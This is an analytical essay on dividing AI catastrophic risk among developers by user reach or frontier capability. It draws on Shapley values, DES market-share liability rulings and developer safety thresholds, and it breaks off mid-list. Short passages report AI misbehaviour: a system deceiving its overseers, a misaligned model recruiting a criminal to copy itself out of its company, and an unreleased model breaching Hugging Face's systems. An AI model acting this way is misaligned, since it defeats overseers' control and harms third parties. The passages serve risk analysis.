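# Deployment reach and frontier capability as measures of an AI developer's share of risk

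## What it means to give each developer a share of AI risk

A small number of companies build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which can hold a conversation, write software and carry out long pieces of work on their own. Many researchers think these systems could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone attack a power grid or by acting against the people who run them. Two possible measures of each company's share of that risk are reach and frontier capability, and a company can rank first on one and last on the other. Reach is how widely people and institutions use a developer's AI. It can be measured by users, revenue or integration, which is the degree to which hospitals, banks and other critical systems depend on that AI. Frontier capability is what a developer's most capable model can do, whether or not the developer has released it.

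Experts already place much of the responsibility on developers as a group. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 specialists over three rounds and let them revise their answers after seeing their peers' reasons. For 18 of 24 types of AI risk, the panel put the probability of a catastrophic outcome within five years at 10% or more on average, if organisations and governments carried on as usual. Catastrophic outcomes included, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. These probabilities are expert judgments, not calibrated frequencies. The panel considered general-purpose AI developers and governance bodies the most responsible for dealing with the risks. It treated developers as a single category, so its answers don't show how to divide the responsibility among them.

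### Shares, thresholds and marginal contributions

ISO/IEC Guide 51, the basis for many product-safety standards, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies that definition to AI. Multiplying probability by severity gives the expected harm, so a 1% chance of an event that kills a million people is an expected harm of 10,000 deaths. A developer's risk share is the fraction of the total expected harm attributed to that developer, and all the shares sum to one. If the total is 10,000 expected deaths, a developer with a 30% share is responsible for 3,000 of them. The total excludes any harm attributed to attackers, careless users or governments, so it has to be settled before the shares are calculated.

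A legal threshold, unlike a share, only determines whether a law covers a company or model. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) point out in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* that the EU AI Act presumes a high market impact once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the Union. The presumption applies equally to a model with 11,000 such users and one with 11 million. Röttger and colleagues propose reach as one criterion for coverage but do not discuss using it to divide total risk among companies, so that use extends their argument.

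The more tempting mistake is to confuse a developer's share of risk with its marginal contribution, which is how far the total risk would fall if that developer stopped and the others carried on. A commenter on *marginal risk is bs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, worked through a case with three developers. Each has an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and a 10% chance of having made it safe by then. The first to build one determines the outcome. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, and multiplying by the 90% chance that the AI is unsafe gives an 89.28% chance of catastrophe. With two developers, the chance is 86.4%, so each developer's marginal contribution is 2.88 percentage points. The three contributions add up to 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the risk that the three companies jointly create.

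Marginal contributions can also add up to more than 100%. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, consider a worker who smoked, inhaled asbestos and developed lung cancer. The risk of the disease is 0.12% with neither exposure, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both. Removing only the smoking would cut the worker's risk by 85%, and removing only the asbestos would cut it by 79%. Treated as shares, these figures add up to 164%, because the two exposures multiply each other's effect and each figure includes the whole interaction.

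Luo and colleagues repair this with a rule about causes. In some workers only smoking matters, and it takes all the responsibility; in others only asbestos does. Where the disease needs both exposures, or where either would have been enough, the two split the responsibility equally. Where the worker would have fallen ill anyway, neither takes any. Nobody can observe which type a given worker is. But if neither exposure ever protects anyone, and nothing unmeasured distorts the rates, the unknown proportions cancel out and the four rates suffice:

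Smoking: (4.51 + 0.95 − 0.67 − 0.12) / (2 × 4.51) = 51.77%

Asbestos gets 45.57% by the same method, and the remaining 2.66% belongs to the worker's background risk. The three parts sum to one.

The smoking figure is also the average of two marginal contributions, what smoking adds when it comes first (0.83 points) and what it adds when asbestos is already there (3.84 points), divided by the total. That average is a simple case of the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory that takes the mean of what each party adds on joining, across every possible order of joining. *Interconnected risk contributions* (2014), a study of US financial sectors, uses this method to divide the risk of a whole financial system so that the institutions' shares sum exactly to the total. In the LessWrong example, the first developer to arrive adds 72 points of risk, the second 14.4 and the third 2.88.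 Averaging over all orders gives each developer 29.76 points, a third of the total.

The method requires an estimate of the risk from every possible combination of parties. *Measurement and Internalization of Systemic Risk in a Global Banking Network* (2014) gets these numbers from a mathematical model of how banks are linked. Three AI developers form seven combinations and ten form 1,023, and for catastrophic AI risk there is no agreed estimate for any of them. The LessWrong example also leaves out interactions between developers. They use similar technology, so their failures may come together, and an additional rival may push the others to take more risks. Reach and frontier capability are attractive largely because they can be measured, at least roughly, while the share of risk they stand in for can't be observed directly.

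Derek Parfit argued that it is a mistake to judge an act by its agent's share of a joint result, which is an objection to giving developers shares of risk at all. Suppose a group will save 100 lives with or without you, and you could save ten others by working alone. If you join the group, you get a share of the credit for saving 100 lives, but no additional lives are saved. Parfit's point seems right for decisions about what to do next. On that view, a developer deciding whether to stop should ask what difference stopping would make, which depends on what competitors' models can already do.

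This argument is less convincing as a reason to drop shares altogether. If two people shoot a victim at the same moment and either bullet would have killed, neither shot changed the outcome, yet someone has to answer for the death. Parfit himself thought we must then consider the two acts together. Petersson, in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, takes such cases to show that an act can belong to a harmful set through some causal link other than its marginal contribution, and that this link may make the act wrong. *marginal risk is bs* gives a more practical example, arguing that a laboratory whose poor security carries a 1% monthly chance of starting a pandemic does not become acceptable because a second laboratory is just as careless.

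### Misuse, misalignment and structural risk

The right way to divide a risk may depend on how the harm comes about. Misuse risk is the risk that people deliberately use AI to cause harm, as when a hacker has a model help with an attack on critical infrastructure. Misalignment risk is the risk that an AI system pursues aims its developer and users did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes one example, a system that gives its human overseers convincing answers it knows to be false.

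Structural risk arises from how AI changes incentives, dependence and power, without any one bad actor or faulty model. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, give a nuclear example. If AI lets a state track its rival's missile submarines, the rival can no longer count on being able to strike back, and in a crisis both sides come under pressure to attack first, even though the software works as intended and nobody has misused it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such situations to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. They assume that in many of these situations, changing one agent's behaviour would barely change the risk. This assumption is a problem for measuring marginal contributions, because every developer's contribution can be close to zero while the total risk stays large.

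Other authors classify the risks slightly differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts them into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, which arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy. Shah and colleagues separate honest mistakes from misalignment, and expect mistakes to cause severe harm much less often. These categories can overlap in practice. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a fatal crash in 2018 in which an Uber self-driving car detected the victim in time, but engineers under pressure to impress a new chief executive had switched off the emergency brake. The crash had first looked like a failure of the car's vision.

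### Hazard and exposure

Disaster researchers break risk into parts, including hazard, which maps loosely onto capability, and exposure, which maps loosely onto reach. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or activity that may cause death, damage or disruption. Exposure is the presence of people, housing and other assets where the hazard can strike. A violent earthquake is a great hazard, but it poses little risk under an empty desert because there is little there to harm. The glossary in UNISDR's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* (2015) adds vulnerability, or how easily exposed people and assets come to harm. With vulnerability held constant, the simplest formula for risk is hazard times exposure.

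*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies the scheme to AI and adds a fourth element, response, which covers preventive measures. For a developer, these are the safeguards (filters, refusals, monitoring and access limits) that reduce the harm from a model of a given capability.

Capability resembles hazard because it limits the worst that a model can do or help someone do. Reach resembles exposure because it determines how many people and institutions a model's faults can affect. Röttger and colleagues write that a widely used model with a political or racial bias can shift the views of millions of people a little at a time, even if the model is far from the frontier. They think such harms are almost certainly occurring already, but they do not think reach alone can plausibly cause a catastrophe. Frontier models might cause one, though experts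 disagree about the probability.

The comparison with earthquake risk is imperfect because people exposed to an earthquake live where it strikes, whereas the victims of a pathogen designed with an AI model may never have used the model. Röttger and colleagues count only people who interact with a model directly, which is sensible because counting indirect contact would include every internet user. Multiplying reach by capability also means that a model no outsider can use has zero reach and therefore zero risk, however capable it is. Whether that result is sensible depends on the kind of risk.

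### Developers A, B and C

Three hypothetical developers show that deployment reach and frontier capability can rank developers in opposite orders. Developer A has 900 million users and a model that can complete 8-hour tasks. Developer B has 100 million users and a model that can complete 16-hour tasks. Developer C has a model that can complete 24-hour tasks, but only its own staff use it. This is an extreme case of internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model within the company.

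| Developer | Outside users | Task length | Share by users | Share by task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 million | 8 hours | 90% | 17% |
| B | 100 million | 16 hours | 10% | 33% |
| C | none | 24 hours | 0% | 50% |

Each share is the developer's figure divided by the sum for all three developers. For A, that is 900 million out of a billion users and 8 hours out of 48. A's user count is realistic. OpenAI's ChatGPT had passed 900 million weekly users by February 2026 and 1.2 billion by December, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item relaying a Bloomberg report.

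The task lengths follow a measure that METR, a testing organisation, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Testers time human experts on a set of tasks, then estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. An 8-hour model can do about half of the tasks that take an expert eight hours, and it usually needs much less time than the expert. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the result is weak evidence of skill in other fields, such as biology. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so a real C could not have measured its model exactly with that set of tasks.

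Shares by task length also assume that danger is proportional to hours, so that a 24-hour model is three times as dangerous as an 8-hour one. That may not be true, because hours of task length are points on a scale of difficulty and can't simply be added up as users can. If danger grew by the same amount with each doubling of task length, counted from one minute, the shares would be about 30%, 34% and 36%. If an attack were possible only for a model above 20 hours, C's share of that risk would be 100%.

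### What the shares could be used for

The choice of measure matters most when it determines how much developers pay. A levy collected before any harm has happened could charge each developer in proportion to its share of risk. To raise $1 billion, the levy would charge A $900 million if shares were based on users, or about $167 million if they were based on task length. C would pay nothing under the first measure and $500 million under the second.

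Courts assign liability after a harm has occurred, and they often do not divide it. Kaiserman (2017), in *Partial Liability*, observes that a defendant in tort law, the law of civil wrongs, is usually liable for the whole loss or for none of it, and argues that defendants should be liable only to the degree that their wrongdoing contributed to it. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* proposes using cooperative game theory to treat cases with several wrongdoers systematically. Practice can be far from either idea, as in the British case *Sienkiewicz v. Greif*, which Luo and colleagues discuss. Asbestos at work had raised the claimant's risk of mesothelioma, a cancer, by only about 18% over the background level, so the workplace accounted for about 15% of the total risk. The UK Supreme Court held the employer fully responsible because it had materially increased the risk.

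For safety duties, such as testing models or guarding them against theft, a natural rule is to make effort proportional to expected harm. Saeri and colleagues cite the risk-management standard ISO 31000 for similar advice. They also divide responsibility into who is able to address a risk, who ought to, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. A developer's share of risk is mainly relevant to the third. For example, a developer might have a small share of a risk and still be the only company able to test the model that creates it.

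Moral blame is the hardest to divide into shares, because the blame borne by different developers need not add up to a fixed total. Before B entered the market, A had all the users and a share of 100%. B's arrival with 100 million new users cut A's share to 90%, but A had changed nothing about its model or conduct, so it would be odd to think A less to blame than before.

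## The case for counting users, revenue and integration

The basic argument for reach is that a fault in an AI model does little damage while few people use it, but can distort decisions across an economy once hospitals, employers and lenders all rely on the model. This is true even if a rival has since built something far more capable. Supporters of reach are mostly trying to decide which models a law should cover, and some of their arguments apply to risk shares better than others.

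### Risk from dependence

In finance, systemic risk is the risk that a whole system breaks down, as when local bank failures in the 1930s spread through the banking system. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, apply the idea to AI. Research on banking looks for the danger in the links between institutions, and they think AI law makes a mistake when it looks only at the abilities of single models. They assess systemic risk by the scale of the harm, by whether it damages groups or institutions beyond the sum of individual losses, by whether anyone can reverse it, and by how unpredictably it spreads. It can arise at four levels:

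| Level | How the harm spreads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | Many services depend on one model, so its faults appear in all of them | A biased language model distorts hiring, lending and content moderation at once |
| Several models | Models with similar data or designs fail together | Financial firms' models react alike and make market swings worse |
| Model and platform | A large platform amplifies what a model produces | Grok, a model built into the social network X, produced sexual images of people without their consent |
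| Model and institution | Governments, banks or police build a model into important decisions | Predictive policing software carries past bias into decisions about resources |

If risk shares were based on these levels, each level would need a different count. The first would be measured by the number of people and services using a model, the third by the platform's whole audience, including people who never typed a request to Grok, and the fourth by the number of institutions that depend on the model. The second is harder to measure because a joint failure arises from the similarity between models. As with smoking and asbestos, part of the harm comes from the combination, and no developer's own user count captures it.

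Models well behind the frontier already cause harm of this kind. Hacker and colleagues point to ordinary image generators that people use to make fake nude pictures, and to ageing AI systems that keep failing in banks. They also cite a study of hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. It found a rate of 40% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 29% for its successor, GPT-4. But the newer model would still produce more false statements in total once it answered about 1.4 times as many questions as GPT-3.5.

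In their view, the EU AI Act handles such cases badly because it defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. They consider several readings of "specific" and conclude that it most likely requires the risk to be markedly greater in the most advanced models than in others. Under that reading, a risk that is high in every model would not count as systemic. The definition also creates what they call a moving target problem. When a rival releases a better model, an older one can lose its status as a systemic risk even though the same people still use it for the same purposes. The EU's Digital Services Act largely avoids this problem because it singles out online platforms by their number of users.

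The moving target problem is less serious for shares than for legal categories. Shares sum to one, so any developer's share falls when a rival adds risk. Suppose developer C replaces its 24-hour model with a 48-hour one. Developer A's share by task length drops from 17% to 11%, though A's model and users have not changed. If total expected harm has grown in proportion, from 48 units to 72, A is still responsible for 8 units. The problem returns when the amount to be divided is fixed. Under the $1 billion levy, C's upgrade would reduce A's bill from about $167 million to about $111 million.

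Hacker and colleagues concede that lawmakers may regulate only some models for practical reasons, such as sparing small companies or drawing a clear line, as long as the law does not imply that other models are free of systemic risk. They also think the most advanced models are especially likely to be used in many fields, which is partly why they link large-scale discrimination to those models. If the most capable model is usually also the most popular, reach and frontier capability will often rank developers in the same order. The choice of measure then matters mainly for developers like C, whose best model has few users or none.

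### Counting the people who use a model

Röttger and colleagues, writing for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, propose measuring reach by counting only direct users, meaning people who give a model an input and get a response. This includes people who type a question into a chatbot or upload a document for analysis, but not people who read an AI-written article or whose email passes through an AI spam filter.

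They are concerned about the harm a biased model does by gradually changing its users' beliefs. For example, a model might argue against AI regulation whenever the subject comes up, repeat gender stereotypes in the stories it writes, or give misleading answers about climate change. If such a bias changed the mind of one user in a thousand, A's model would change 900,000 minds and B's would change 100,000. Each developer's share of users would then equal its share of the harm, provided both models were equally biased and their users equally persuadable.

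These harms come from ordinary use, with no attacker involved, so some of the usual precautions at the frontier, such as protecting a model's trained parameters from theft, do little about them.

Measuring reach is simplest for apps and websites. The company running the service counts the registered users who send a model more than a set number of requests in a period such as a month. Röttger and colleagues would set the minimum above one request, to leave out people who try the model once, but low enough to include casual users. If a service does not require registration, the company would count internet addresses instead, which is less accurate because one person may use several.

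Many people reach a model through an API, a connection that lets other software send it requests. The company offering the API can count the accounts that use each model, but a single account may belong to an app with many users. Suppose 1,000 companies build apps on B's model and each app has 50,000 users. B would count 1,000 API users instead of 50 million. Adding those 50 million to B's existing 100 million would raise its share from 10% to about 14%.

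To reduce this undercount, Röttger and colleagues propose that the companies running such apps report their own users and that a regulator add up the figures for each model. They expect double counting, for instance of people who use the same model through two services, to have a negligible effect. Only companies above a certain number of users would have to report. Röttger and colleagues suggest a threshold in the thousands, which they expect would cover hundreds of companies, and the regulator could adjust it to capture, say, 90% of all users. A second threshold, probably in the millions, would determine when a model's reach matters for its legal status.

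Estimating risk shares would not require the second threshold, and the first would distort them only slightly. If the reports covered 90% of users, the share of a developer whose users were all reported would look about a ninth too large. The bigger obstacle is access to the data. Röttger and colleagues reject public indicators such as downloads, search traffic and news coverage, because none of them shows how many people use a model in a given month. They also reject surveys, since most people don't know which version of a model they are using. This matters less for risk shares, because respondents would only need to know whose product they use. Röttger and colleagues accept that surveys might give reasonable estimates for whole products or families of models.

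The study's concession that reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes is a serious problem for dividing catastrophic risk among developers by user count. Reach could still multiply a danger from another source, as exposure multiplies hazard, but the user count would then be only one factor in the calculation.

However, the concession does not cover every kind of reach. Röttger and colleagues set aside the use of models in critical settings such as infrastructure, healthcare and finance, which they describe as an alternative conception of reach. A model with 500 users in the control rooms of a power grid adds almost nothing to a count of users, but it could do more damage in an afternoon than a chatbot with 5 million casual users. The best argument for connecting reach to catastrophe therefore depends on integration.

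### Market share in the courts

American courts have already divided responsibility for serious harm by market share, in lawsuits over diethylstilbestrol (DES). Doctors prescribed this synthetic hormone to pregnant women from 1947 to 1971 to prevent miscarriages. Some of the women's daughters developed cancer, typically more than a decade later, and by then few could find out which company had made the pills their mothers took. About 200 companies had made the drug from the same formula, and pharmacists often handed out whichever brand they had in stock.

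A person suing over an injury normally has to prove which defendant caused it. California had relaxed this rule in *Summers v. Tice*, where two hunters carelessly fired toward the plaintiff at the same time. Since nobody could tell whose shot hit him, each hunter was liable for all the damage unless he could prove the shot was not his. That solution seemed unfair for DES, where any one of 200 companies might have made the pills and only five were involved in the appeal.

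In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California used sales in place of proof of causation. The plaintiff had to sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug. Each company would then pay a fraction of the damages equal to its market share, unless it could show that it had not made the pills in question. A company with 4% of sales had probably caused 4% of the injuries, but it would pay 4% of the damages in case after case, including those where another company had made the pills. Over many cases, its payments would roughly match the harm done by its own product.

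Justice Richardson objected in dissent that a company could have to pay even when it had more likely than not played no part in the plaintiff's injury. This objection is strong against a judgment in a single case but weaker against risk shares, which describe a developer's contribution to a total without implying that it caused any particular injury.

In *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1989), the New York Court of Appeals went further. It set each company's liability by its share of the national market, while admitting that this would not match the injuries the company had caused in New York. It justified the rule by the amount of risk each company had created for the public at large. A company had to pay even if it could prove, for example from its pill's memorable shape, that it had not made a particular plaintiff's pills, because such proof did not make it less culpable. Each company owed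 only its own share, so plaintiffs received less than their full damages when some manufacturers were missing from the case.

*Hymowitz* is probably the DES ruling closest to a risk share, since it divides responsibility by the risk each company created and doesn't increase one company's share to cover another's. It also shows why a court might accept a crude measure. Wisconsin had asked juries to assess how much risk each company had created, with market share as one of several factors. The New York Court of Appeals called this the most refined approach but feared delay and inconsistent results if juries in hundreds of cases each had to assess scores of companies. Even market share was hard to establish, and California's courts spent years on it before settling on national figures.

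### Whether AI models are interchangeable enough

Dividing damages by market share makes sense only if every unit sold is equally dangerous. Courts express this by requiring products to be "fungible". In *Beyond Market Share Liability*, Rostron (2004) finds that courts use the word to mean that products do the same job, look the same or pose the same risk. Similar function and appearance help explain why a victim can't identify the manufacturer, but only equal risk justifies dividing the damages by market share. The drug DES posed equal risk because all the companies used the same formula, so a company with 5% of sales had created about 5% of the risk.

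Few other products have passed the test. By Rostron's count, courts had applied the doctrine to only five besides DES in almost 25 years, including a vaccine, a petrol additive and asbestos brake pads. They refused to apply it to lead paint and latex gloves because the amount of the harmful substance varied between products. Courts have continued to refuse it since then. The law firm Reed Smith's survey of the cases, *The Continuing Demise of Market Share Liability*, cites a federal ruling from March 2025 that the doctrine cannot apply in California to corner guards for shelving.

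Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, nevertheless argues that market-share liability suits AI because a few very large companies dominate the industry, their models work in similar ways, and some harms may appear only years later, as with DES. These are good reasons to expect victims will sometimes struggle to identify the model that harmed them, but they don't show that the models are equally dangerous. Models built by similar methods can differ in their abilities and in how well their safeguards work. B's model can complete tasks twice as long as A's, so an hour of use is unlikely to carry the same risk with both. Models come closest to being equally dangerous for gradual harms such as bias, but Hacker and colleagues cite evidence that even bias varies between models and contexts.

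For products with unequal risks, Rostron would adjust the market shares or replace them. Laboratory tests could show how dangerous one company's vaccine is compared with another's. With guns, courts could use the injuries they can trace to particular manufacturers to divide liability for the injuries they can't trace. Lawyers in the litigation over PFAS, the chemicals in some firefighting foams, similarly build on market-share principles but look for evidence of whose products were present at representative sites, according to the National Law Review. AI companies could offer comparable evidence by letting investigators sample records of how people use their models.

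For AI, the adjustment multiplies each developer's users by the risk per user. If B's model is three times as dangerous per user as A's, B's 100 million users count as 300 million, and its share rises from 10% to 25%. B would account for half the risk only if its model were nine times as dangerous per user. C has no users, so its share stays at zero however dangerous its model is.

No adjustment helps when only one manufacturer's product has the defect. Rostron accepts this limit, because companies whose products lack the defect have not contributed to the risk. The same limit would apply if training had left only B's model with a dangerous hidden aim. Dividing the resulting harm in proportion to users would assign 90% of it to A, whose model did not contribute to it.

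### How the three measures differ

The courts also had to decide what to count. DES pills came in different strengths, so a company's share of pills could differ from its share of the drug. Rostron reports that Washington's highest court let trial judges compare pills of the same kind when they knew the dosage, and otherwise use total milligrams, revenue or another reliable measure. The choice of unit can also determine whether products seem to pose the same risk. One court accepted market-share claims over petrol containing between 2% and 15% of an additive, which makes sense if the court was counting the additive and not the petrol. Another court rejected such claims over petrol containing up to 5% benzene. AI has no standard unit like the milligram, and a developer's share can vary greatly depending on whether it is measured by users, revenue or integration.

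Free consumer services have many users and little revenue for each. According to the DoNews report on ChatGPT, only a little over 100 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users pay. Business services have fewer users and more revenue for each. A bank might run a model all day through a handful of accounts and spend millions of dollars on it. Suppose developer A earns $10 billion a year, mostly from consumers, and developer B earns $30 billion, mostly from businesses. Suppose also that 100 hospitals, banks and power companies could not operate normally without an AI model, and that 80 of them rely on B's.

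| Measure | Developer A | Developer B | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 900 million | 100 million | 90% | 10% |
| Annual revenue | $10 billion | $30 billion | 25% | 75% |
| Dependent institutions | 20 | 80 | 20% | 80% |

A would pay $900 million of a $1 billion levy based on users, $250 million of one based on revenue and $200 million of one based on integration. Someone who favours reach as the measure therefore still has to choose between users, revenue and integration.

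The number of users is the natural measure when the harm works through people's beliefs. Röttger and colleagues also prefer user counts to revenue or staff numbers for deciding which companies must report, because even a small company can serve many people. Revenue reflects heavy use that a count of users misses, and companies already record it. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) suggests revenue as one input for estimating how risky each company is, along with computing power and the number of parameters in its models. Under this proposal, if an AI company caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other companies would cover the rest in proportion to their riskiness.

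Revenue also depends on price. If B doubled its prices and kept all its customers, its share by revenue would rise from 75% to 86% without anyone depending on it more. A developer that gives away an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, may earn nothing from people who use it every day.

Integration is the hardest of the three to measure. Counting institutions gives a village clinic the same weight as a national payment system and ignores how easily each could manage without the model. A hospital that can switch to another model within an hour depends on its current AI developer much less than one that would need six months. Financial regulators face a similar problem when they score banks partly by how closely they are connected to others, but no agreed score exists for AI developers.

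Companies that distribute another firm's model complicate all three measures. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, for example, offers Anthropic's model Claude. Under the method of Röttger and colleagues, Amazon would report how many people use Claude through Bedrock, and the regulator would add them to Claude's total. Revenue is harder to attribute, because a distributor may keep part of what the customer pays. If B sold everything through a cloud company that kept a third of the $30 billion, B's revenue would be $20 billion and its share would fall from 75% to 67%, though the same 80 institutions would still depend on its model.

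A distributor may also create some of the risk itself. Hacker and colleagues argue that Microsoft can't judge the conversational AI in its search engine, Bing, by testing the model alone, because Bing's reach turns the model's errors into a problem for society. As Bing's operator, Microsoft may therefore be responsible for some of the resulting harm, whoever developed the model. That part has to be subtracted from the total before the rest is divided among the developers.

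Recent legal proposals would divide liability among the companies in such a chain. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, treats the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else alters the model substantially and unforeseeably. It would set each company's share of liability by how much it contributed to the harm, and it would void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability to its business customers.

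Those contributions are hard to prove when different companies supply the data, train the model, adapt it and deploy it, as *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) observes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that outsiders often can't trace a harm to a particular design choice, partly because companies don't publish full information about how they manage risk. *Where Intention Goes* suggests borrowing from American law on polluted sites, where each contributor pays for its share of the clean-up and has to produce the evidence if it disputes that share. The paper's proposal would also reduce a developer's liability when a company further down the chain removes the model's safeguards. A count of users doesn't adjust for this. If a distributor removed the filters from B's model, everyone who used the altered version would still count towards B's reach.

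## The case for looking at the most capable model

Supporters of using frontier capability argue that a count of users treats them all as equally risky unless it is adjusted for what each model can do. A chatbot with a billion users can't help anyone build a biological weapon if it lacks the knowledge, while a stronger model with a few thousand users might. AI developers have made the most detailed versions of this argument in their safety frameworks, which describe when a model becomes dangerous enough to need extra protection. Each framework covers the precautions one company takes with its own models, so using capability to divide risk among developers takes the argument further than the frameworks do.

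### Harms that require a certain level of ability

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve frameworks, nine of which contain capability thresholds. These are levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm unless its developer adds safeguards. Google DeepMind sets its thresholds by tracing the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then working out the minimum abilities each would require. If a model falls short of that minimum, adding users doesn't create the risk.

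The thresholds for biological and chemical weapons specify who would get help, and with what:

| Developer and level | Who gets help | What the model makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices with basic relevant training | Creating a known biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts | Developing a highly dangerous new threat |
| Google DeepMind, level 1 | Attackers with low to medium resources | Severe additional harm compared with a world without generative AI |
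| Microsoft, High | People with a scientific or technical education | Developing and delivering a known weapon |

The choice of baseline matters once several models pass a threshold. OpenAI compares its model's help with the tools available in 2021, whereas Meta asks how far its model would "uniquely enable" an attack. Suppose A's and B's models could both help a novice make a known pathogen. Compared with the 2021 tools, each model adds the full risk. On Meta's test, either company could argue that its model adds almost nothing because the other exists. Marginal contributions have the same problem. Risk shares need a baseline like OpenAI's, from before any of the models existed.

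Companies revise these thresholds often. Anthropic used to have one for models that could significantly help people with an undergraduate-level technical background make and use such weapons. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how the company substantially rewrote its framework in February 2026, and Anthropic changed one of the thresholds again in May. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July.

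OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra Critical for cyberattack capability, making it the company's first model with that rating. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI had rated earlier models one level lower, at High. In August 2026, when Astra was still unreleased, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. Further tests then showed that it had.

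If an attack on a power grid requires a model with Critical ability and only one developer has such a model, that developer accounts for all of the risk of that attack. Its share falls if a rival reaches the same level, but not if a rival with a less capable model gains users.

### When a single use is enough

A biased model needs millions of conversations to shift public opinion, but one person who releases a contagious pathogen could start a pandemic. If only developer B's model can help a novice make such a pathogen, a single attacker among B's 100 million users is enough, and developer A's 900 million users add nothing to this risk.

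This argument works best if the model's help is reliable. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, points out that OpenAI's High threshold for biology leaves it unclear whether the model would enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. If it enables all of them, the first attacker succeeds and the number of others hardly matters. If it enables 0.01%, a thousand attackers have about a 10% chance of producing at least one success and ten thousand have a 63% chance, so the number of people with access matters a great deal even when one success is enough to cause the harm.

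According to the same commentary, biological and cyber misuse are relatively low-stakes when a company offers its model only through an API, because small-scale misuse would probably come to light before large-scale misuse, and the company could then withdraw the model. This reasoning seems stronger for hacking, where early attacks can be minor and leave traces, than for a contagious pathogen, where the first visible misuse may be the outbreak. It doesn't apply to open-weight models, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

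### Danger before a model has users

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires a model at the High level to have sufficient safeguards before release. If a model reaches the Critical level, it needs them during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. The stricter rule makes sense only if a model can be dangerous without any outside users.

OpenAI applied this reasoning in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) accepted that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capability. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training,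 a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold. A month later, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for requiring structured safety documentation to continue any such run at the frontier.

A developer has some incentive to make its models sound powerful, but these delays were expensive, which makes the concern more credible. If OpenAI is right, a measure leaves out a real source of risk when it gives developer C a share of zero because it has no outside users.

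### How frontier abilities spread

Abilities that only the best models have today soon appear in cheaper ones. OpenAI's o1 was among the most capable models in the world when it was released in December 2024, and it scored 142.7 on an index of general ability published by the research group Epoch AI. Eight months later GPT-5 mini, a smaller and cheaper model, scored 142.0, which is within the margin of error for o1's score.

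A dangerous ability found at the frontier gives some warning of what many models will soon be able to do. That is a good reason for a regulator to watch the frontier, but a weaker reason to increase the leader's share of risk. If C's 24-hour ability becomes common within a year, other developers' models will cause much of the later harm. C would bear some responsibility if those developers had stolen its model or copied its methods, but much less if they would have reached the same level at the same time without it.

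### From test results to a single score

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit requires a way to measure capability, and so does estimating a developer's share of risk from its most capable model.

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) describes a method, developed for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, for identifying models with "high-impact capabilities" under the EU AI Act. The worked example covers 33 models and four benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning with ten possible answers per question, GPQA-diamond contains science questions that can take an expert over half an hour, MATH-level-5 contains hard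 mathematics problems, and HumanEval tests programming. A full version would add tests of longer software and machine-learning tasks.

The calculation has five steps:

1. Put the results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. Subtract each column's average from its entries and divide by a measure of their spread, so that a benchmark doesn't count for more just because its results vary more.
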